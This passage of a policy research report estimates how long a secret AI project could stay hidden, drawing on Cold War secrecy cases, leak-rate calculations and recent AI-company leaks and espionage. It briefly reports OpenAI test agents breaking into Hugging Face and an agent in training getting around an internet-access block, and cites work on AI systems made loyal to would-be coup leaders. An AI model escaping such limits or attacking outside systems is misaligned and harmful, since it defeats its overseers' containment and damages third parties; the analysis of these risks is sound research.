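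In August 1969 the CIA's director restricted information about the project to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010, *Project Azorian*). Three years later, several senior defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling it. They objected to the cost and the political risk, and doubted that the wreck was worth it. President Nixon overruled them, and their disagreement does not seem to have reached the press.

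The ship began work in July 1974. Two Soviet naval vessels watched it for almost 14 days without discovering what it was doing. The crew piled crates on the helicopter deck in case the Soviets tried to land. During the lift the submarine broke apart, and a large section fell back to the seabed, so the CIA planned to return for it.

That plan failed because burglars had broken into the offices of a Hughes company in June 1974 and stolen papers, including one that linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI for help, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes how their search attracted attention, and by autumn journalists had heard rumours. CIA director William Colby persuaded several of them to delay publishing.

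Officials expected the secret to get out. On 23 January 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained to President Ford that so many people had to hear about covert operations that "it is bound to leak", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. The *Los Angeles Times* published a first account about two weeks later, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story nationally on 18 March. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the wreck, and the White House cancelled the second attempt.

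The government refused to confirm or deny the story. The secretary of defence wanted to admit the basic facts, but Colby argued that an admission would force Moscow to react, as Eisenhower's admission had after the loss of the U-2 in 1960. The project therefore became what Robarge's *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* calls one of the CIA's "most open secrets".

The Glomar Explorer's cover lasted about five and a half years, long enough for the first lift but not the second. An AI project could likewise finish training its model in secret and then be exposed while its leaders were still planning how to use it.

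### Boyce and Kampiles

Christopher Boyce and William Kampiles, both in their early twenties, sold satellite secrets to the Soviet Union. Boyce was a clerk at TRW, a California company that worked on CIA satellites, and had access to a vault of secret documents and messages. From 1975 a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, sold the material at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. The authorities arrested Boyce and Lee in January 1977. Boyce later said he had turned against the government after seeing evidence that the CIA was interfering in Australian politics.

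Kampiles was a junior CIA officer who resigned in 1977 and took a manual for the KH-11 with him. The KH-11 was a new satellite that sent its pictures to the ground electronically instead of dropping film. In 1978 he sold the manual to a Soviet officer in Athens for $3,000. The Soviet Union had the manual months before his trial made the satellite widely known.

Boyce handled messages and Kampiles had a reference book. Neither designed the satellites, so a count of the engineers who understood them would have missed both men. The equivalents in an AI project would be the people who manage the document system or who use the finished model but did not help train it. The table of knowing insiders above omits the model's users.

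### How each secret came out

| Programme | Known headcount | What first exposed it to the public | What stayed secret for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | 25 at project headquarters | Soviet forces shot one down in 1960 | Much of the CIA's own history, until 2013 |
| A-12 | Over 1,800 at the test site | The White House announced a related plane in 1964 | The CIA's main records, until 2007 |
| CORONA | Unclear | Unclear | The photographs, until 1995 |
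| HEXAGON | Over 1,000 at one contractor | Visible launches and magazine articles in the 1970s | The camera and its makers' work, until 2011 |
| F-117 | 2,500 at its base | A crash in 1986 | Details of its performance, after 1988 |
| Glomar Explorer | Unclear | A burglary, followed by press reports in 1975 | The CIA's own history, until 2010 |

Most of these exposures began when planes crashed or flew over towns, or when burglars stole a document, rather than when an employee decided to talk. Insiders then helped reporters interpret what had happened, as the *Post*'s sources did. An AI project would have fewer such accidents because its model stays inside a data centre, but a model that attacked outside computers or behaved strangely in public could also attract attention.

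The Soviet Union knew about the U-2 almost four years before the American public did. It also knew about the satellites; *60 Minutes* reported in 1975 that American and Soviet intelligence officials knew about each other's, though neither side discussed them publicly. Soviet radar could detect a plane overhead, and Soviet intelligence could buy documents from people like Boyce. The A-12 might not have stayed hidden from the Soviets either, since American officials expected a new Soviet radar to track it.

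The Glomar Explorer is the exception, because the Soviet Union learned its purpose from the American press. Soviet sailors could see the ship clearly but believed it was a mining vessel, or at least could not prove otherwise. An AI data centre is more like the Glomar Explorer than the U-2, because it is not in a rival's airspace and its purpose is hard to see from outside.

### What an AI project could copy

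A government could reproduce several of the conditions that helped keep these programmes secret. It could use an ordinary-looking employer, as the CIA did with Perkin-Elmer and Hughes. An existing AI company would be even better cover in most ways, because its chip orders would surprise nobody. But reporters follow AI companies closely, whereas few would have thought to ask an optics firm in Connecticut about spy satellites.

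A secret AI project would be easier to isolate than a secret plane. The A-12 and F-117 needed deserts because they had to fly, but Perkin-Elmer could build HEXAGON's cameras in the middle of a town. An AI company could likewise put its secret team in an ordinary office, far from the data centre, as long as other employees could not see the team's code or results.

Hiding the spending would be harder. In 1963 the CIA's director expected the A-12 and its Air Force versions to cost about $700 million, or very roughly $7 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A government could pay for a project through a company's normal contracts, but money was part of the reason both the A-12 and the F-117 became public.

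A state can also threaten its contractors with prison. Oscar Berendsohn, who helped design HEXAGON's optics, said in an interview that just speaking the programme's name "could have landed me in prison" (Bobowick, in *Finally Speaking Secrets From The Cold War*). A company acting alone can only sue or dismiss people. Prosecutors may charge someone who steals trade secrets, but saying the name of a company's project is not normally a crime.

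A project could copy the mushroom tank by giving researchers harmless work on a public model while they wait for clearance. Vetting is slow, so leaders in a hurry might let people start before they were cleared, or choose only those who already had clearances, which would exclude many of the best researchers.

### What it could not copy

HEXAGON's engineers believed in what they were doing. Berendsohn compared them to the people who built the first atomic bomb and said the country had trusted them with its security. Spy satellites also helped the United States negotiate arms limits, so even an employee who feared nuclear war had reason to support them. AI researchers, however, disagree about whether building more capable systems is safe. A government might persuade many of them that a rival will otherwise build such systems first, but finding hundreds of experts with no doubts would be much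 harder.

The older workers had also grown up during the Second World War, when posters warned people against careless talk. One employee's wife mentioned this when explaining why she had never asked questions. Boyce and Kampiles had the same kind of clearance but were a generation younger.

AI researchers also come from many countries and change jobs often. People born abroad can keep secrets, as Pressel did for 46 years. But he had lived in the United States for about two decades before he worked on HEXAGON, so investigators had people to interview and records to check. Many AI researchers arrived more recently and have relatives and former colleagues in countries that a secret project would want to hide from.

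The researchers' knowledge is also valuable to other employers. A HEXAGON engineer who left Perkin-Elmer had few places to use his knowledge of giant film cameras in orbit. A researcher who leaves a secret AI project can use its training methods at almost any AI company, perhaps without meaning to reveal anything. Even if the new employer only sees the recruit avoid certain approaches because they "won't work", that would save it time and suggest that somebody has already tried them.

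The upper limit on the leak rate from HEXAGON's working years is 150 per million person-years. At that rate, the middle AI project, with 760 person-years among knowing insiders, would have an 11% chance of public exposure. But HEXAGON's workforce was exceptionally loyal, so this limit could be too low for AI researchers who could leave at any time and might object to the work.

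## What the historical record supports

Comparing the historical cases shows which patterns hold in different countries and kinds of work. Two more cases belong in the comparison because each involved thousands of people and stayed secret from the public for decades.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. At about the same time, it started a large new programme to develop them with genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of Biopreparat's first defector, reports that the organisation had tens of thousands of employees, including several thousand scientists and technicians who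 worked on potential weapons.

Biopreparat had two cover stories. Local people heard that its institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. The second story was that the institutes were preparing defences against a biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the institutes were developing biological weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people (0.7%) had this clearance. More must have guessed, since Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could have failed to understand the work.

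Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that the Soviet programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. He and a co-author interviewed some of its former scientists, all of whom had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but the claim gave anyone with a troubled conscience a reason to stay quiet.

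Western governments were already suspicious. After anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States protested several times, and Soviet officials denied everything. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

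Britain and the United States raised the matter with Moscow in May 1990 but said they wanted to settle it quietly. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to the programme in 1992. Zilinskas recalls in an earlier article that many people outside the security world heard of it only in 1994, when a British newspaper named Pasechnik. Governments often keep such discoveries to themselves. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of nuclear intelligence, argues that states often want to publicise other countries' violations but fear revealing how they found out.

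Even Soviet leaders had trouble getting the truth about the programme. A 1990 memo describing it to Mikhail Gorbachev contained some false information, and Yeltsin later complained that officials were obstructing his deputies' enquiries.

If Biopreparat averaged 20,000 employees over the 17 years before Pasechnik defected, his one defection gives a leak rate of about 3 per million person-years. Counting only the 0.7% of employees with the special clearance raises the rate to about 410 per million. The true rate for people who understood the work is probably between the two.

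### Bletchley Park

During the Second World War, Britain read many of Germany's secret messages at Bletchley Park. Between 9,000 and 10,000 people worked for the codebreaking organisation at its peak. Germany did not find out during the war that Britain was reading its messages, but the Soviet Union did. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, smuggled decrypted German messages to his Soviet contact.

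The British public did not get a full account until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. The government could have tried to stop the book but let it appear. Officials were already interested in an official history of wartime intelligence, partly because revelations about Soviet spies had damaged the reputation of Britain's secret services.

If an average of 5,000 people worked at Bletchley over six years, one known spy gives a rough rate of 33 per million person-years (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 190). If 9,000 former staff then kept quiet for the 29 years until 1974, the rule used above for events that never happened gives a similarly rough rate of public exposure of at most about 11 per million person-years. Many of them had seen only a small part of the work, so the limit would be higher for people who understood what Bletchley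 had achieved.

### The cases compared

The table counts years from roughly when work began. Dimona has two rows because its reactor became known long before its bomb material did. Dimona's "rival" is the United States.

| Secret | People | Years until a rival state knew | Years until the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 485,000 hires | About 1 | 3 | Spies, then an official announcement |
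| Bletchley Park | 9,000 to 10,000 at its peak | About 3 | About 35 | A spy, then a former officer's book |
| Dimona's reactor | Unclear | Almost 3 | Almost 3 | Tips and photographs, then a leak by a US official |
| Dimona's bomb material | 150 in the plant | 3 to 10 | 24 to 28 | Intelligence reports, then a French book and Vanunu |
| Iraq's calutrons | 7,000 to 27,000 | About 9 | About 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
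| Biopreparat | Tens of thousands | About 17 | About 20 | A defector, then an official admission |
| U-2 | Unclear | About 2 | 5 to 6 | Radar, then the loss of a plane |
| A-12 | Over 1,800 at the test site | Unclear | About 4, in part | An official announcement |
| CORONA | Unclear | Unclear | Up to 37 | Declassification, perhaps after earlier reports |
| HEXAGON's camera | Over 1,000 at one company | Unclear | 45 | Declassification |
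| F-117 | 2,500 at its base | Unclear | About 8 | A crash, then press reports |
| Glomar Explorer | Unclear | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | A burglary, then press reports |

Eight rows have dates for when both the rival and the public found out. In five, the rival knew at least two years before the public. In the other three, both found out at about the same time.

All 12 secrets were kept from the public for almost three years or longer, which is about as long as the large AI project would need. Rivals found out sooner. In four of the eight cases where the date is known, they knew within about three years. If these eight cases were a random sample of secret projects, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 16% to 84%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

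Headcount poorly predicts how long these secrets lasted. The Manhattan Project had the largest workforce and hid its work from the Soviet Union for about a year, while Biopreparat hid most of its work from the West for 17 years. Foreign intelligence officers' access to the scientists probably mattered more than the number of people who knew. Soviet officers could meet American scientists in American cities, but few Western officers could meet Soviet scientists in the Soviet Union.

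### How secret nuclear programmes came to light

The record of nuclear weapons programmes is more complete, because researchers have tried to list all of them. Baker cites a count of seven countries that sought nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four of them: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

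Iraq had just lost a war, which gave inspectors unusual powers. In the other three countries, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. The IAEA heard about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Baker is convinced by the argument that American intelligence told the IAEA about Iran's first two secret sites before an opposition group, which usually gets the credit, revealed them. Iran reportedly declared a third site only after learning that Western agencies had found it.

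Intelligence agencies can find such sites with satellites and intercepted messages as well as informants, so an analyst can't calculate a leak rate from these cases. The cases suggest that a rival's intelligence service is more likely than an international inspector to find a site first.

Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a nuclear weapons programme that had stayed secret, but gives two reasons to think there are few such programmes. First, states often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, both of which require others to know about the weapons. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new leaders or changed circumstances can lead a government to reveal an old programme, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

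The first reason is weaker for AI. A bomb that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, but a secret AI model could still do research or plan cyberattacks. The second reason applies to AI as well, since a new government might expose its predecessor's project, though perhaps only decades later.

### Cases that are missing

Like Grimes's three scandals, the table leaves out secrets that never came out, so it makes secrecy look harder than it is. Even Biopreparat is only partly known. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet documents are still classified, and that the officers and officials who ran the weapons programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Almost everything outsiders know comes from people on the civilian side, and if they had kept quiet too, Biopreparat might not be in the table.

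Secrets that came out very early are also missing from the historical record, which makes secrecy look easier than it is. If a newspaper exposes a project in its second month and the government cancels it, few historians will write about that project. The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park are famous partly because they grew so large and achieved so much before the public heard of them.

Suppose governments start ten secret projects. Reporters expose three within six months, four become public after ten years, and three never become public. A historian who finds only the four that became public after ten years will conclude that such secrets always come out after ten years, which is wrong for the other six.

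Leaders may also avoid projects they don't expect to keep secret. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, examined declassified American attempts to undermine foreign governments during the Cold War. They found that leaders were less likely to choose covert action in countries with dense communications networks, where exposure was more likely. If governments choose AI projects the same way, the secret ones will tend to be those with the best cover. Past successes would then be a poor guide to whether a project with average cover would stay secret.

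### Whether secrets last less long now

Most of the secrets in the table date from before the internet. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), Peter Swire argued that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now tend to come out much sooner. Swire, a Georgia Tech professor, had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's leak.

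In a summary for Just Security, he gave three causes. The first was computing, which lets a leaker publish files without a newspaper's help and lets strangers combine small clues. Amateur astronomers, for example, can track spy satellites. The second was that agencies now rely on contractors who change jobs often, and some have named classified programmes in their LinkedIn profiles. The third was that agencies now target the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, so more people feel they have a right to know about the spying.

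The third cause hardly applies to training an AI model inside a data centre, but the other two do. As evidence for the second, Swire reports that none of the many intelligence officials he spoke to called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90% of employees there would.

Swire's main example is weaker evidence about insiders. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records covering 22 million government employees and family members. The theft shows that large databases are vulnerable, not that employees have become more likely to reveal secrets.

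Later writers have mostly agreed with him. Aldrich and Moran (2019), in *'Delayed Disclosure'*, also see government secrecy declining, mainly because of technology, and expect the decline to speed up. They also say that many intelligence contractors feel little commitment to the national security state. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) cites the smartphone photographs that revealed Russian troops in eastern Ukraine in 2014. But the inside of a data centre is much harder to photograph than soldiers in a foreign country.

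Recent secrets also pose the same problem as Herbig's recent spies, because the longest-lasting ones are still unknown. If a secret that began in 2010 lasts as long as HEXAGON's camera did, nobody can add it to the comparison until 2055. The known recent secrets would therefore look short-lived even if secrets still lasted as long as they used to.

If Swire is right, the effect on an AI project could be large. A half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of secrets to come out. A secret with a half-life of 25 years has a 5% chance of coming out within two years, compared with 24% if the half-life is five years. These half-lives are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either for secret research projects.

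### What a dozen cases can settle

Biopreparat shows that tens of thousands of people can work on a secret project for years without the public learning its purpose. A rival learned Bletchley Park's secret three decades before the public did, so a lack of news reports is weak evidence that rivals don't know about a project.

Claims about how often something happens need many more cases. For example, dictatorships plausibly hide projects from rivals for longer than democracies do, but the evidence depends on how an analyst dates the discovery of Dimona. If the early reports about Dimona's bomb material count as discovery, the two dictatorships, Iraq and the Soviet Union, hid their projects longest among the eight dated cases. Chance alone would put both in the top two once in 28 times. If Dimona's secret instead lasted until American doubts ended in the late 1960s, Iraq drops to third, and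 chance would put both dictatorships in the top three about once in nine times.

The cases are also too few and too varied to show how many insiders a project can have before exposure becomes likely. A government ran or paid for every project in the table, so none shows how long a company could hide a frontier model from its own government.

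## How well AI companies keep secrets now

As far as outsiders know, no AI company has hidden anything as large as the projects compared above. But they do try to keep many smaller secrets, such as safety test results and the abilities of unreleased models. What happened to those in 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence of how today's AI researchers handle secrets.

### Stories from unnamed insiders

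The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises people at AI companies who want to raise concerns. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws on 30 selected cases of people speaking anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026, and describes the 16 that AIWI considers related to safety. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in that year than named ones in almost a decade.

Seven of the 16 cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. In one OpenAI case, in April 2025, eight people familiar with the company's testing told the *Financial Times* that it had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. A single source can be enough to expose a secret. AIWI credits one anonymous Meta employee with revealing a 200-page internal policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it.

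None of the 16 cases concerns Google, even though its Gemini report listed 1,254 contributors. Its staff may talk less, or AIWI may have missed cases at Google.

The list is mixed. One case is about delays to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, which has little to do with safety. Another is about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics, many of whom spoke under their own names. In a few cases, some or all of the sources worked for the US government. On the other hand, AIWI listed only a selection of cases, so the true number of leaks must be higher.

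Even so, the list gives a rough leak rate for OpenAI. Leaving out the subpoenas, there were six cases in a year. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and presumably fewer before that, so its staff accumulated at most 4,500 person-years:

6 / 4,500 ≈ 0.0013, or 1,300 stories per million person-years

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 490 to 2,900, so even the lower end is twice Grimes's high rate of 245. At 1,300 per million, the 380 knowing insiders in the middle AI project would have just over a 60% chance of producing at least one such story in two years. Some sources may have been former employees or outside partners, which would make the rate for current staff lower.

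AIWI also lists several sources in 13 of the 16 cases, and more than 30 in one of them. This supports the earlier point that leaks are not independent. A reporter who has heard from one employee can call others.

But these stories are much less serious than the exposure of a secret project. Most revealed something new about a company, product or decision that the public already knew about. Anonymous Meta engineers said that Llama 4 Behemoth was not ready, but Meta had already announced the model. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that sources told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot, and gave its internal code name. None of the 16 cases revealed a frontier model that outsiders didn't know existed. Either employees keep that kind of secret better or the companies had no such model to hide.

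Companies also release a lot of this information themselves. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, with OpenAI as the source, that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. An insider may have tipped off the newspaper, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* shows that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the problems on the record. Counting every news story about an unreleased model as a leak would therefore overestimate the leak rate.

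### What stayed hidden

Some secrets lasted longer, even when many employees knew them. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their research. Executives told employees at a company meeting that April but did not tell the public, and the *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024. Harris and Harris cite press coverage of it as a sign of weak security, but it is also evidence that a company's employees can keep a secret from the public for about 15 months.

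OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023. If about that many heard the news, they kept it out of the press for 15 months, or roughly 470 person-years. One exposure in that time gives a rate of about 2,100 per million person-years, close to the rate from AIWI's list. With only one event, though, the confidence interval runs from about 50 to 12,000. Even at a rate of 2,100, the story had a good chance of staying hidden for a year because so few people knew it.

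In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. One of the models involved had not been released, and the attack revealed its existence without any help from an insider. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model but had not publicly named it by 1 September, and the name stayed secret through weeks of intense press attention.

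OpenAI reported its next incident more quickly. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot on 20 September, and OpenAI reported this five days later. As with the historical cases, this record excludes incidents that companies never disclosed.

### The Google engineer who took 2,000 pages

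The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He had access to confidential information about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports that from May 2022 to April 2023 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

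During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work. Google found out in late 2023, after learning that he had given a public talk to investors in China.

About a year and a half had passed since the first upload, as long as the lean AI project would need. Google might have taken even longer to notice if Ding had not advertised his company. His lawyer argued that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. If that many employees did have access, Google was barely compartmentalising this part of its work.

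A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that, while copying the files, Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

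The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

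Ding's case is clearly theft, but whether it was also espionage depends on his intent. Under this report's definition, intending to help a foreign rival company would be enough. The distinction hardly matters for a secret project, because a competitor would get its methods either way.

### The Nvidia affair and other spying allegations

A case at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is much less clear. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November 2026 to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026) confirms that he resigned on 12 November.

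The claim that she was spying for China remains an allegation. Some US intelligence officials believe it, but Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*, which relays Reuters, reports that officials disagree about the strength of the evidence. On the day of the resignation, the attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. China denies that she is a spy. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe the affair had compromised company secrets or national security, according to Myers and Moran's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). Jensen Huang denies any wrongdoing, and the investigation was still open on 22 November, according to Bloomberg's *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*.

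The case therefore can't count as a leak in any estimate, but it does show how slowly such suspicions reach the public. The German article *Druck für die NVIDIA-Aktie?* summarises a *New York Times* report that President Trump had heard about the intelligence roughly a year before the newspaper published it. The report did not claim that Jensen Huang had knowingly passed on information. Reuters could not confirm the briefings. If they took place, American officials kept quiet about a suspected spy for about a year, as governments did in several of the older cases.

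A foreign spy may not need an insider's cooperation if employees work in public. The Los Angeles Times also reports that prosecutors have charged a Russian man with gathering information on employees of a technology and defence company in Palo Alto. They allege that his handlers sent him to a coffee shop near the office to photograph the employees' laptop screens.

Spies could also steal secrets through rented data centres. Shah, a former US Commerce Department official, and Feldman write that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several customers at once (*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, 2026). Short-term local contractors often replace the servers, and one of them could plant a listening device or a modified part. Shah and Feldman give no example of this happening to an AI company. But a secret project that rented part of such a building would have to worry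 about the other customers and their technicians, whom the headcounts above don't include.

Harris and Harris claim much more than these cases show. They say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that analysts should assume it knows all their current training methods. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officials and AI researchers, but most of their evidence is anonymous and some of it is redacted. Several of the people they quote also want tighter government control of AI. The claim is plausible, since one Google employee was able to copy files for almost a year, but outsiders can't check it or use it to estimate a leak rate.

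### Researchers who change jobs

AI researchers often move between competing companies. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, according to AIWI. Harris and Harris estimate that a ten-minute conversation between experts can convey methods worth billions of dollars.

The courts offer companies limited help in protecting their secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that engineers hired by OpenAI had taken source code and other secrets with them. The judge dismissed a first version of the case in February 2026 and permanently dismissed a second on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

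She also ruled that asking a candidate about earlier work does not amount to inducing him to reveal trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. The ruling did not settle how much information moved between the companies, but it means a rival can legally hire researchers and question them about their experience, as long as it does not push them to reveal secrets.

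Many of these researchers were born abroad. A senior researcher at one leading American company told Harris and Harris that the share there was "well over 50%". Former intelligence officials told them that China pressures researchers through relatives who still live there, for example by restricting the relatives' healthcare or careers. Such pressure could make a loyal employee talk, and a project would find it hard to detect the pressure from the employee's behaviour.

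But a project that hired only citizens could still have spies, because citizenship is a poor test of who will spy. All 209 people in Herbig's study were Americans, and so were most of the Los Alamos spies.

### Agreements, leak hunts and the law

Fear of retaliation is one reason AI staff speak anonymously. OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported them. Confidentiality clauses are still normal in the industry, and companies look for people who break them. A leak in February 2026 made one such effort at OpenAI public. According to AIWI, the company's security team built a special version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents, and gave it news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

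California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to the press.

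An EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules from August 2026. In May 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which proposed similar protection for AI staff and contractors nationwide, including those who have signed confidentiality agreements.

If these laws work, a company will find it harder to hide a dangerous model from its government. They could also reduce leaks to the press, because a worried employee would have someone else to tell. They would be less useful to people in a state-run project. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and an American official who receives a report may work for the government that is keeping the secret.

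### Whether a state-run project would leak less

One reason to expect far fewer leaks from a state project is that the penalties are harsher. Even Ding received less than a year in prison for taking 2,000 pages, whereas revealing national defence information can bring up to ten years for each offence under the US Espionage Act. A state can also watch its staff more closely. According to AI Frontiers, the NSA responded to Snowden's leak by requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and by monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. Such checks might well have caught an engineer who spent a year copying files into his notes.

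The best precedent is the HEXAGON satellite programme, where company engineers worked under government secrecy rules. They probably caused fewer than 150 public exposures per million person-years, about a ninth of OpenAI's rate.

A state project might leak too, because the state would have to hire many of the same people, and their habits might not change quickly. Harris and Harris say that friends in the industry told them about confidential training runs as early as 2020, when the two had no official role, and that leaks are still "extremely common". Some secrets would also have spread before the state got involved. If it took over a team of 300 researchers and 20% refused the new conditions or failed their background checks, 60 people would leave knowing who was on the project and how it had begun.

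It is uncertain how many researchers would refuse to work in isolation. Dean Ball expects top engineers to choose a start-up over an isolated site. Harris and Harris suspect that many would accept the isolation because they see the work as a calling. Both could be right about different people. But researchers who see the work as a calling may be the most willing to break the rules if they come to believe the project is dangerous.

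The gap in leak rates between AI companies and secret government programmes may also be smaller than it appears. The rate for OpenAI counts news stories, whether or not anyone identified the source, while the rate of 0.08 per million for clearance holders counts only identified leakers. Counting news stories that quote unnamed officials on classified matters would give a much higher rate for the government.

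A reasonable range for a state-run project's rate of public exposure is from HEXAGON's limit of 150 to OpenAI's 1,300. That would give the middle project a chance of public exposure between 11% and just over 60%. The lower part of the range is more plausible if the project starts with cleared staff on its own site, and the upper part if a government takes over a company's team in a hurry. Even then, OpenAI's rate is probably too high, because most of the stories behind it did their sources little harm and revealed nothing as closely guarded as a secret model.

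Clearances and prison terms would probably do less to stop espionage than to stop leaks to the press. A person who leaks to a newspaper usually wants the public to know, so the leak starts a search for its source. Spies hide their thefts, and both Los Alamos and Google took a long time to notice them. The Los Alamos rate, which gives the middle project a 20% to 50% chance of having a spy, is therefore still a sensible warning for a state-run project that a rival is actively trying to penetrate.

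## Whether automated AI research would shrink the circle of insiders

Every estimate so far has assumed that people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, a secret project could run with far fewer insiders who know about it, and they are the people most likely to expose it.

### The case for a smaller circle

Researchers and engineers make up 300 of the 380 knowing insiders in the middle AI project. If AI systems could do their work, the project's leader would not have to hire most of them, and former colleagues and rivals would see fewer experts disappear. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Faster research would also give the remaining insiders less time to expose the project. The AI systems themselves would be hard to detect, especially,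 as Scher notes, small models that run on consumer hardware.

Automation could also change what kind of people remain. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize power by having AI systems do much of this work instead, including systems that developers had made loyal to particular leaders. The same reasoning applies to a secret AI project. A leader who needs 100 experts instead of 1,000 can choose the ones most likely to approve, rather than having to accept some who may come to object.

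### How much of the research AI does now

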